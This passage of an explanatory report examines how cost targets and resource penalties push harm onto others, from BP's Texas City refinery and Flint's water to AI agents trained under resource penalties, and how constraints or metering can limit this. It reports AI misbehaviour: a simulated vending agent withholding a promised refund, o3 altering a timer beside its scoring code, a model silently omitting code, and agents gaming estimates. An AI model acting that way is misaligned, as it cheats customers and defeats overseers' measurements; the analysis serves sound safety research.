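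Two other findings make a causal link more plausible. In an earlier experiment, which Toffolutti and colleagues cite, researchers added a cleaner to one ward for six months and then to another for six months. MRSA infections fell by 27% and rose again after the cleaner left. *Cheap and Dirty* (Elkomy, Cookson and Jones, 2019) controls for effects specific to each trust and each period, and also finds that contractors were cheaper, cleaned less well and were associated with higher infection rates. This result fits Hart and colleagues' model, because a cleaning schedule is much easier to write into a contract than a standard of cleanliness.

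### Flint's change of water source

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River. Officials expected to save about $5 million over two years while a new pipeline was under construction. The river water was more corrosive than Detroit's, and the city didn't add the chemicals that keep lead from dissolving out of old pipes. The city returned to Detroit's water in October 2015.

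The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues compared blood tests from children under five in Flint, Michigan, in 2013 and 2015, before and after the city switched its water source. The share with high lead levels rose from 2.4% to 4.9% across the city, and from 4.0% to 10.6% in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water. Children outside the city, whose water source hadn't changed, had no significant increase. That comparison, the pattern across neighbourhoods and the known chemistry of lead pipes are strong evidence that the switch raised children's exposure to lead. The blood tests can't show how much it harmed any one child, or how far the water contributed to an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that killed at least 12 people in the area.

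By one widely reported estimate, corrosion treatment for Flint's water would have cost about $100 a day, or under $75,000 over two years. If so, the city could have kept nearly all of its expected savings without exposing residents to lead. The mistake was leaving out one cheap treatment, which a budget that counted only the cost of water gave no reason to include. The state and other defendants later agreed to pay residents about $626 million, more than a hundred times the expected savings. Flint is only one city, so it can't show how often cost-cutting causes this kind of harm.

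### AI agents that keep the money

The clearest example of an AI agent saving money at other people's expense comes from a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses. Models manage a simulated vending machine for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize their final bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, because every dollar mattered. The model finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. No real customer lost anything. Because the instructions encouraged ruthless behaviour, the result doesn't show what the same model would do under ordinary instructions.

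*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to be careful about rewarding an agent for its bank balance. In its main example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent stays there forever. With a wait of 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/1,000 per step, one-fiftieth of what the agent earns by staying. Money is usually a means too, and even a small reward for holding it could keep an agent from spending it on what the owner wanted.

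An agent that maximizes profit can raise its score by overcharging customers, winning more of them, or spending less, whereas an agent penalized for its own resource use can only do its task better or use less. The costs the second agent passes on to others depend on which resources count toward the penalty. If refunds count, it has the same reason as the vending agent to withhold them. If only tokens count, it may use the fewest by approving a refund as soon as a customer complains, without checking the claim, which satisfies the customer at the shop's expense.

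In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use, partly because it lacked documentation and adequate tests. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish each task where the code passed, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. An objective based on passing tests can therefore leave out a reviewer's time. The agent was not penalized for using tokens or time, so the result can't show that a resource penalty makes this worse.

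The best evidence for that step is the earlier experiment in which a length penalty led Qwen3-4B to leave out code it should have copied, though the researchers didn't measure how much of a user's time this would take up. A more direct test would train two copies of a coding agent, one with a penalty and one without, and record how many minutes reviewers spend on each copy's work.

### When passing on a cost is efficient

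Passing work to someone else reduces the total cost whenever that person can do it for less than the agent saves. Suppose a coding agent is unsure what a customer requires. It could find the answer by searching old records, which would use $4 worth of computing, or by asking a colleague whose time costs $60 an hour. If the colleague needs two minutes to answer, asking costs $2 and is the better choice. If the answer takes ten minutes, asking costs $10 and the agent should search. An agent charged only for computing will ask in both cases, while one forbidden to interrupt anyone will search in both.

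Similarly, a hospital patient who no longer needs surgeons nearby can often recover in a nursing home for less. HHS, the US health department, published a report noting that Medicare might have intended its change to increase the use of nursing facilities and home care. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the researchers who found more deaths in nursing homes said that moving dying patients there wasn't necessarily a bad trend. Sending home a patient who is still unstable is harder to defend, because a family may be less able than a hospital to handle an emergency.

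Agreement helps because the recipient usually knows the cost better than the agent does. A nursing home that accepts a patient for an agreed fee has judged that the fee covers its costs. If the hospital pays that fee, it will transfer the patient only when doing so saves more than the fee. But when a daughter cares for her father at home without pay, her time doesn't count against the hospital's budget, so the hospital may send him home even if her time is worth more than the hospital saves.

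Agreement means little if people don't know what they are accepting or can't refuse. Flint's residents would have shared in the city's savings as taxpayers, but a state-appointed emergency manager was running the city, and officials told residents the water was safe. Even when a transfer lowers the total cost, the person who takes on the work can be worse off. If an agent saves $10 by giving a colleague $6 of work, the two are $4 better off together, but the colleague is $6 worse off unless somebody pays for the time. Both would be better off if the agent paid the colleague between $6 and $10.

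## Cost targets and lost safety margins in organizations

When an organization drops a safety margin, the harm comes later, if at all. This makes the loss harder to notice and object to than an early hospital discharge, which burdens the patient's family immediately.

### Why safety is easy to cut

Suppose a plant spends £100,000 a year on inspections that lower the yearly chance of a £20 million accident from 2% to 1%. Stopping the inspections saves £100,000 a year but adds £200,000 to the expected yearly loss, so it is a bad decision. However, the saving appears in the next budget, while an accident that year is unlikely. A manager who stops the inspections and changes jobs after three years has a 94% chance of leaving before an accident happens, compared with 97% for a manager who keeps them. Even after ten years, about 82% of plants that stopped inspecting would have had no accident.

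When an accident happens, its cause is hard to establish. The cut doubles the risk in this example, so about half of the accidents at plants that made it would have happened anyway. A worn pipe may also burst years after somebody cancelled its inspection, by which time the plant has new managers and different equipment.

Hazardous plants usually have several defences, so that no single failure causes an accident. This makes the effect of each cut even harder to see. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year and an accident costs £10 million. The plant has three independent defences, each of which costs £150,000 a year to maintain and fails to stop the fault one time in ten.

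| Defences left | Chance that the fault causes an accident | Expected loss per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | £1,000,000 | £300,000 |

A department that drops its own defence saves £150,000 and adds £90,000 to the expected loss, which looks reasonable if the other two defences still work. But if a second department drops its defence on the same assumption, the two together save £300,000 and add £990,000 to the expected loss, even though nine years in ten will still pass without an accident.

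### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how such decisions add up. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) represents all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes out of business beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third.

Inside the space, people have a lot of freedom and constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third edge.

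People usually notice when money runs short or the workload becomes too heavy, but they may not notice the work becoming unsafe, because breaching one of several defences has no visible effect. How close one department is to an accident also depends on what other departments have done to their defences, as in the example above.

Rasmussen illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. People in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management and scheduling had each tried to save time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. In Rasmussen's view, preventing the final mistake would only have postponed such an accident, because another ordinary slip would have triggered it later.

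The model also implies that a wider safety margin may not last, since people adapt to it and use it up. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while they continue.

Rasmussen's model has no numbers, so it can't predict how fast an organization will drift toward the limit of safe operation or how close it already is. The model also draws on accidents, so it doesn't show how many organizations faced the same pressures and stayed safe. Rasmussen notes that workers hardly ever follow rules exactly, so after an accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke one. Budget cuts are also common, so finding one before an accident is weak evidence that it was the cause.

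### BP's refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest official account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), for which investigators interviewed 370 people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

The cuts began under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. Between 1992 and 1999, fixed costs fell by 52% and maintenance spending by 41%. BP merged with Amoco in 1999, and BP's chief executive told business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. One refinery leader considered the new target unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full.

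Texas City's managers came close to meeting the cost target. They cut inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills. In one year they reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%. The central training department later shrank from 28 people to 8. In the part of the refinery that exploded, one control-room operator took over the work of two.

The bonus scheme encouraged these choices. "Cost leadership" determined half of the bonus, and safety determined a tenth. For 2003–04, the only measure of safety was the rate of recorded injuries.

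#### The drum and the flare

The unit that exploded had a blowdown drum, a tank that collects whatever the emergency valves release. The drum was a 1950s design that vented straight into the air through a stack. A flare system would have held back the liquid and burned the gas. Amoco's standards required a flare whenever a unit had major modifications, but in 1997 Amoco replaced the old drum with a similar one.

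In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it big enough for this one as well. Leaving the unit out allowed a narrower pipe, which saved $150,000. The refinery's manager chose the narrower pipe, with the instruction to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". (Connecting the unit would presumably have cost more than that, so $150,000 is not the price of the missing flare.)

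Later that year, the team on an environmental project considered converting the drum. After the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed its aim to meeting a legal limit on benzene waste, which was measured, unlike the risk of an explosion. They could meet that limit without changing the drum.

#### The warnings

BP's own staff and consultants warned of danger every year from 2002. A study that year found more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years and raised serious concerns about a major accident. A follow-up linked the refinery's condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. In 2003, auditors described a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent only budgeted money, even when it couldn't cover the risks they had identified. In 2004, three serious accidents killed three workers and caused at least $30 million of damage.

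Late in 2004, BP's refining executives nevertheless asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The head of the Texas City site objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. In January 2005, consultants reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the 1,080 employees they had surveyed. Employees said the company rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan listed the risk that someone would be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months.

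#### The explosion

While restarting a distillation tower after maintenance, operators pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. A miscalibrated gauge showed the level falling, and an alarm failed to sound. In a press release, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) estimated that the liquid was 158 feet deep twenty minutes before the explosion, compared with a normal depth of six and a half feet. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably exhausted.

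The liquid overflowed into the blowdown drum and shot out of its stack. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the drum. The investigators concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

#### How a falling injury rate hid the danger

In July 2004, the refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever. This rate mostly reflects accidents such as slips and falls, which happen often enough for managers to see a trend from year to year. Explosions are too rare to show a trend, and they have different causes, such as a broken gauge on a tower, which wearing a harness or holding the handrail does not guard against.

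Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year, but they did not affect bonuses. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

Until 2003, bonuses also depended on whether staff completed the actions that safety reviews called for. The refinery completed 95% of these actions in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and its process safety manager said the rate had fallen since the measure was removed from the bonus formula. Two years at one refinery is weak evidence, but the drop is what one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about workers with one measured task.

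#### BP's objection

BP accepted that the accident was preventable but disputed the role of budgets. A company spokesman said that BP's own inquiry had not identified funding decisions as a root cause (EHS Today's *CSB*, 2007). According to the fuller defence in Snow (2006), maintenance spending had risen by 40% in five years and was above the industry average per barrel processed, and the injury rate had fallen by 70%.

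The investigators replied that most of the additional money went to complying with environmental rules and making repairs after breakdowns, which left too little for preventing further breakdowns. Both sides can be right about the figures, because a neglected plant costs more to run.

The evidence that budget pressure contributed to the explosion is strongest for the drum, because Amoco and BP turned down several chances to replace it, mainly because of cost. It is harder to show that the 1999 cut caused the explosion. Some of the failures would also have been cheap to avoid. For example, contractors' trailers stood near the drum because the spot was convenient for work across the road. That fits the pull towards less effort that Rasmussen described better than the pull towards lower cost.

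*Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007) offers some evidence that the problem went beyond one refinery. Merritt, who chaired the Safety Board, compared Texas City with BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, which had failed in 2006. BP's consultants had found that budgets there were based on targets set from above instead of an analysis of risk. The comparison relies on the consultants' report, because the Safety Board did not investigate the pipelines itself. Merritt also noted that Texas City had had nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could be rewarded for cutting costs and leave before the consequences appeared.

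The 2005 BP refinery explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, and the US workplace safety regulator fined BP $21 million. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the board had successfully closed all but one of its 26 recommendations by March 2025. The remaining one is for the regulator to require a safety review of changes such as budget cuts and staff reductions.

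### A hospital short of nurses

Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, wanted to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence from government but required sound finances. In 2006–07 its board set out to save £10 million, about 8% of turnover. It cut more than 150 posts, including nursing posts, although the trust already had few nurses. The Healthcare Commission, the regulator that investigated the trust, reported in 2009 that receptionists without clinical training were assessing patients arriving in the emergency department, and that some nurses had switched off heart monitors because they didn't know how to use them.

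Nurses reported the shortages, patients' relatives campaigned, and in 2007 the Royal College of Surgeons called the surgical department dysfunctional. When national statistics showed a high death rate, the trust's managers blamed the way the hospital recorded its data. The trust won foundation status in February 2008, shortly before the Healthcare Commission began its investigation.

The commission found that deaths among emergency patients were 27% to 45% higher than expected between 2005 and 2008. Newspapers reported this as 400 to 1,200 unnecessary deaths, but Robert Francis, the lawyer who led two later inquiries, warned that the statistics could not support any particular number. Firmer evidence comes from testimony that patients went without food, water or help to reach the toilet. In 2013, Francis concluded that the trust had put cost control and its own interests ahead of patients'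 safety.

The savings target can't explain all of this. The death rate was already high before the 2006 cuts, and staff were also under pressure to move patients through the emergency department within four hours.

### Two spacecraft for the price of one

Under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy, NASA landed Mars Pathfinder in 1997 at a fraction of the cost of earlier landers. It then budgeted about as much to develop two spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, as it had spent developing Pathfinder. NASA lost both in 1999. A review team led by the retired aerospace executive Thomas Young concluded in 2000 that the project had been underfunded by at least 30%.

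NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter failed in September 1999 because of a unit error. Software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but NASA's navigators treated the numbers as newton-seconds and so underestimated the effect by a factor of about 4.45. The spacecraft came within about 57 kilometres of the surface, too low to survive. Navigators had noticed that its path looked wrong, but they raised this informally instead of using the system for reporting anomalies.

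NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December 1999. Investigators thought its software had probably mistaken the jolt of the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Engineers had tested the legs with wrongly wired sensors, and after fixing the wiring they didn't repeat the whole test. To save money, the project had also left out a radio link for the descent. Such a link is of little use when a landing succeeds, but without it NASA could never confirm what had gone wrong.

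According to Young's team, NASA headquarters thought it was setting goals, while managers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory heard non-negotiable demands and did not press their concerns about risk. Some of the development staff worked 60 to 80 hours a week. After the losses, NASA cancelled a lander planned for 2001 and reorganized its Mars programme. A well-funded team can also confuse its units, so the shortage of money explains the missed checks better than it explains the original error. Young's team still supported smaller, cheaper missions, provided they had adequate reserves.

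### Comparing many firms

Accident inquiries examine only disasters. If nine in ten refineries had cut their budgets, investigators would find a budget cut before about nine in ten accidents, even if the cuts made no difference. Measuring the effect of cost pressure requires comparing firms that had accidents with firms that did not.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines the pressure on firms to meet analysts' profit forecasts. A firm that just meets its forecast has often held down spending to do so, while a firm that beats it easily or misses it has less reason to. The data cover 868 US firms from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly injury records from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

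At firms that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, the median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other firms. After allowing for other differences, the researchers estimated that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the firms that met or just beat the forecast. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the difference at roughly 12%, which would mean about four more injuries a year at a typical workplace with 1,000 employees.

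Injuries at these firms were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where workers were producing more. Discretionary spending is an imprecise measure of safety spending, which company accounts don't list separately, and a 10% rise in output per worker went with only about 1% more injuries. The overall effect was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at firms that depended on government contracts, which companies can be denied for poor safety records.

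Firms that just meet forecasts might differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, reduce this doubt by looking at changes in the money available to firms. Injuries rose with debt and unexpected cash shortfalls, and fell when firms received unexpected cash. The fall after windfalls suggests that tight finances had been limiting safety spending.

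#### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. They owned less than 1% of US skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used patient-level Medicare records from 2000 to 2017 to study what happened after private equity firms bought nursing homes (date range from Tradeoffs, *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality*, 2021). Simply comparing death rates would have been misleading because homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients. The study therefore used the distance from each patient's home to nearby facilities. Patients tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live,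 and living near one owned by private equity shouldn't otherwise affect their health.

With this method, the estimated increase in mortality from private equity ownership was 11%. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, this means between one and two more deaths per 100. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell, which helps explain the additional deaths. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance. In a working paper, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the harm falls on a subset of patients.

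#### Fewer injuries after buyouts

Private equity buyouts had the opposite effect on workplace injuries. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues (2021) tracked injury rates at individual workplaces after funds bought companies listed on US stock markets. Injuries fell and stayed lower, and government inspectors found fewer safety violations. The fall was 11% to 15%, based on the government's national survey of workplace injuries, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*.

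Job losses after the buyouts were concentrated in workplaces with relatively low injury risk. This is evidence against the worry that the new owners simply moved dangerous jobs to contractors, much as federal agencies under staff ceilings moved work outside their headcount. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) also found no correlation between falls in injuries and reductions in employment.

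The draft also reports that injuries fell at companies that had been listed on the stock market but not at companies that were already private, and links the fall to relief from pressure for short-term results. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel and with *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022), which found that safety at US coal mines got worse under publicly listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most.

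### When cost pressure does harm

The two private equity results show that an owner's desire for profit doesn't by itself determine whether safety gets worse. Buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw link to more injuries, yet factory injuries fell after buyouts. This may be because injuries cost a factory's owner money. They raise insurance premiums, and a buyer can look up the injury record before paying for the company. In line with this, the more injuries fell, the more likely the fund was to sell shares on the stock market later. A nursing home's owner loses less when a frail patient dies a few weeks early, because few families or buyers could tell that the death was avoidable.

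Cost pressure therefore seems most dangerous when the people who save the money don't bear the resulting harm and can't easily see it. The danger also depends on how much waste is left to cut. Pathfinder succeeded on a low budget, but Texas City's 1999 cost target came after seven years of cuts and was set without regard to the plant's condition.

Warnings help only if someone can act on them. Texas City had plenty of information about its hazards, but some workers feared punishment for reporting problems, and the people who set the budgets were in London. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examines US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. It finds that injuries fell substantially, and it attributes 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and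 1994 to these protections.

### How far a trained agent resembles a firm

Rasmussen's model describes reinforcement learning surprisingly well. An agent in training tries variations, and a resource penalty makes those that use fewer resources more common. If a check prevents a failure once in 10,000 runs and training lasts 5,000 runs, an agent that skips the check has a 61% chance of never meeting the failure. In that case, training would favour skipping the check even if the reward fully penalized every failure that occurred.

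Test scores can mislead developers much as the injury rate misled BP, as when Qwen3-8B became more truthful but less safe after L1 training.

The comparison is weaker on motives. A plant manager may know that a cut is dangerous but expect to be gone before anything happens. An agent has no career to protect, but its reward usually arrives before any delayed harm, which has a similar effect on what it learns. People also resist bad targets. A refinery leader refused part of BP's cut, and nurses at Mid Staffordshire filed reports. The small model that learned to leave out code it should have copied gave no sign of this in its reasoning, so its developers can't count on finding a warning there.

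Copying makes a trained agent riskier than a single firm in one respect. BP's refineries responded differently to the same 25% target, but every copy of a model has the same learned shortcut, so all of them may fail on the same rare input. But developers can also test an agent in ways that would be impractical for a refinery, by running it through thousands of simulated emergencies before anyone relies on it and comparing it with a copy trained without the penalty.

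## Ways to limit cost without hiding harm

A resource penalty rewards an agent for every unit of resources it saves, even when it saves them by skipping a safety check. A designer can instead set a limit on resource use and a minimum level of safety, and reward the agent only for how well it does the task while meeting both.

### Two limits in place of a price

In the database example, suppose the company allows 10 units per migration, counting everybody's work, and accepts at most a 2% chance of a botched migration. Suppose also that the meter records all resource use.

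| Plan | Total use | Chance of failure | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: does the work and checks it | 10 | 1% | Yes |
| B: skips the check | 6 | 5% | No, too risky |
| C: makes the user check | 17 | 1% | No, too costly |
| D: works off the meter | 10 | 1% | Yes, but now identical to A |

The agent chooses Plan A. It gains nothing from using fewer than 10 units, so it has no reason to look for a slightly riskier plan that uses less.

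Mathematicians call this kind of problem a constrained decision process. A program that learns by trial and error can't simply list its plans and cross out the bad ones, so a common method gives each limit its own penalty weight, called a multiplier, and adjusts both weights during training. With λ for cost and μ for risk, the agent's score is

score = task reward − λ × total use − μ × chance of failure (in %)

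After each round, λ changes by 0.1 × (total use − 10) and μ by 0.1 × (chance of failure − 2), though neither can fall below zero. Each multiplier therefore rises while the agent exceeds the corresponding limit and falls while the agent is below it. Lindner and colleagues point out that an ordinary penalty weight can also be read as the multiplier on an implied limit. Here, however, the designer states the limit and training finds the weight.

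Suppose both multipliers start at zero and the agent is using Plan B. Its failure rate is 3 points over the limit, so μ rises to 0.3. Plan B then scores 98.5, while A and C both score 99.7. If the agent tries Plan C next, the additional 7 units raise λ to 0.7, and μ falls to 0.2. Plan A beats C whenever λ is above zero, and beats B whenever μ is larger than λ. The agent therefore returns to Plan B for one round, which lowers λ to 0.3 and raises μ to 0.5, and then settles on Plan A.

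While the agent uses Plan A, its failure rate is below the limit, so μ falls by 0.1 each round. Once μ drops below λ, the agent returns to Plan B. This method keeps only the average failure rate within the limit. Three migrations with Plan A and one with Plan B average a 2% chance of failure and 9 units of use, which satisfies both limits, but the owner of the fourth set of records faces a 5% risk. The designer could apply the limit to every job separately, but that requires estimating each job's risk before it starts. Lowering the limit to 1% would also rule out Plan B, but the designer would already have to know how safe Plan A is.

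Low failure rates are hard to verify. An agent would need 149 consecutive runs without a failure before its developers could be 95% confident that it fails less than 2% of the time. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. Costs are also hard to measure, which weakens the cost limit. If the meter misses the user's time, it records only 5 units for Plan C, and the plan passes. An agent that can hide 8 units can use 8 more on anything else and stay within the limit.

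Two limits can also conflict. If the company cuts its budget to 6 units, no plan meets both limits, and the agent can comply only by turning down some of the work. That is inconvenient, but the company learns that its budget is too small, which it would not learn if the agent skipped a check.

Researchers have tested parts of this approach on language models. Li and colleagues used a multiplier to hold answers to a target length, and Overman and Bayati used one to limit the rate of harmful actions. Each experiment adjusted only one multiplier, so neither shows how well training can enforce a cost cap and a safety minimum together. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became less safe after L1 training with a maximum length, which is some evidence that a cap alone isn't enough. Telling a model its budget therefore doesn't ensure that it makes sensible cuts. Penalizing only correct answers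 for their length removes the reward for giving up, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety either.

### Counting what happens to other people

Another remedy is to put other people's outcomes into the agent's objective. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, score an agent with the formula

score = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of others

where the weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". The agent receives the second part when it finishes, based on how well others could do in the world it leaves behind. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, measures only what the agent itself could still do.

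In the database example, let w be the weight the agent gives to costs its own meter leaves out, including the expected loss from a botched move. Plan A then scores 90 − 5w, Plan B 94 − 25w, Plan C 95 − 17w and Plan D 98 − 13w. Plan A beats B when w is above 0.2 and C when it is above about 0.42. At w = 1, the agent's score equals the full value to everyone, and A ties with D. A modest weight can therefore remove much of the incentive to shift costs, provided the agent can estimate them.

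Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each had to make a box and leave. Both needed the only key to the factory, and each lost a point per step. The first agent learned how to act, while the second followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
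| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key took the first agent one more step and saved the second agent 90 points. An objective that counted only the first agent's steps would have rewarded it for leaving with the key. A tiny weight on the second agent's outcome was enough to prevent this, because the harm was so much larger than the one step saved. A weight above 1 changed who waited but didn't improve the total.

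Too much concern for others can also be wasteful. In another version of the task, the agents worked one after the other, and the first could leave wood and a hammer at the factory for the second. Leaving the wood carried a 12-point penalty. When the weight on concern for others was high enough, the first agent did this even though the second would have lost no more points by fetching the materials itself. The total reward was highest at an intermediate weight.

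The choice of whose outcomes count matters as much as the size of the weight. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the earlier paper in which an agent, Alice and Bob are all heading for an exit. Each step loses a point, and Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden. An agent that gives Alice no weight tramples her flowers, while one that gives her a weight of 1 walks around them. At a weight of 10, Alice's 20-point loss counts as 200 points to the agent, so it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which also forces Bob to take a longer route.

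Designers also have to decide how to combine different people's interests, because reasonable rules can produce different results. In another of the 2021 examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. If the agent maximizes their average prospects, it puts the doll near most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest possible walk. If it counts only losses relative to the doll's starting position, it doesn't move the doll, because moving it would take it farther from one of the others.

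None of these rules helps people whom the designer left out. A coding agent might give weight to the reviewer who reads its work today but none to the engineer who has to repair it next year. Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the right weights hard to find. If people report their own losses, they have a reason to exaggerate. Even if an agent gave Alice a weight of only 1, she could get her fence from it by claiming that she loses 100 points from each trespass.

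An agent may prefer never to finish if its reward accounts for others' prospects only when it does. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if every step has a negative reward, future rewards count as much as present ones, and some way of finishing is always available. Penalizing time is useful here because it stops the agent from delaying forever. The evidence so far comes from small simulated worlds in which the researchers supplied everyone's rewards. They did not address how an agent could learn what real people stand to gain or lose.

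### Metering the whole system

A cap on total use requires a meter that covers every part of the system. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000, though each sees only its own spending. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

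Sterling's solution is a central program, the meta-agent, that sees the whole budget. The other agents can propose purchases but can't make them. The meta-agent checks each proposal against a list of fixed rules, such as the spending limit, and records its decision in a ledger that nobody can later edit. For each refusal, the ledger also shows which rule the proposal would have broken.

Sterling proves that a system with this design never breaks its rules, even if the other agents make mistakes or deliberately submit bad proposals. Because the proof doesn't depend on the agents' honesty, the design has an advantage over asking another language model to approve each purchase. However, the system will still enforce a badly written rule, and a person with authority can approve an exception. Sterling recommends additional safeguards because real software has bugs. The paper includes working code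 for healthcare billing and for handling security flaws, but it doesn't test whether the design reduces cost-shifting by agents under a resource penalty.

The meter also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. o3 was able to alter a timer because its program ran alongside the scoring code. A developer can avoid that by taking token use from the model provider's records and processor time from the machine operator's. If the agent can call subagents and paid tools only through an account the developer controls, their use appears on the same bill.

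Some costs don't produce a bill.

| Cost | How a developer can find it | What the figure may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, processor time and paid tools | Read it from the supplier's records | Work on somebody else's account |
| Subagents | Charge them to the first agent's account | Helpers that the agent reaches by other routes |
| Reviewers' time | Time a random sample of reviews | Interruptions and work done later |
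| Effort by customers or the public | Surveys and complaints | People who give up without complaining |
| Rare failures | Simulated emergencies and past accidents | Failures nobody has thought of |

Measuring the items in the first two rows is mainly an engineering problem, although no measurement will include every helper or successor an agent might create. The items in the other rows have to be estimated, and even rough estimates can change a decision. For example, if a resource penalty saves 50 cents' worth of tokens per task but adds two minutes to a review by someone whose time costs $60 an hour, the company loses $1.50 per task.

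If review times have a standard deviation of ten minutes, a company that times 100 reviews before the change and 100 after would usually miss the two-minute increase. With 400 of each, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. If the company chooses which reviews to time at random after the agent has finished, the agent can't take more care only on the jobs that will be timed.

If an estimate is part of the agent's reward, the agent can also learn to improve the estimate instead of the outcome. An agent that scores better when reviews are quick might write changes that look simple, or split a risky edit into pieces that each seem harmless. Developers could keep some measurements out of training and use them only to check whether the others still measure what they did at the start.

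### A budget that only checks can use

A designer who can't estimate the harm from rare failures can still protect the work that prevents them. One way is to set aside resources that the agent can use only for checking and gains nothing by saving. In the database example, the check in Plan A takes 4 of its 10 units. If those 4 units no longer count against the agent, Plan A scores 94, the same as Plan B.

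The protected budget removes the reward for skipping the check but doesn't give the agent a reason to run it. The designer also has to require the check, for example by withholding the task reward until a separate program has compared the old and new records. Even then, the protected budget doesn't address cost shifting or hidden work, so Plan C still scores 95 and Plan D still scores 98.

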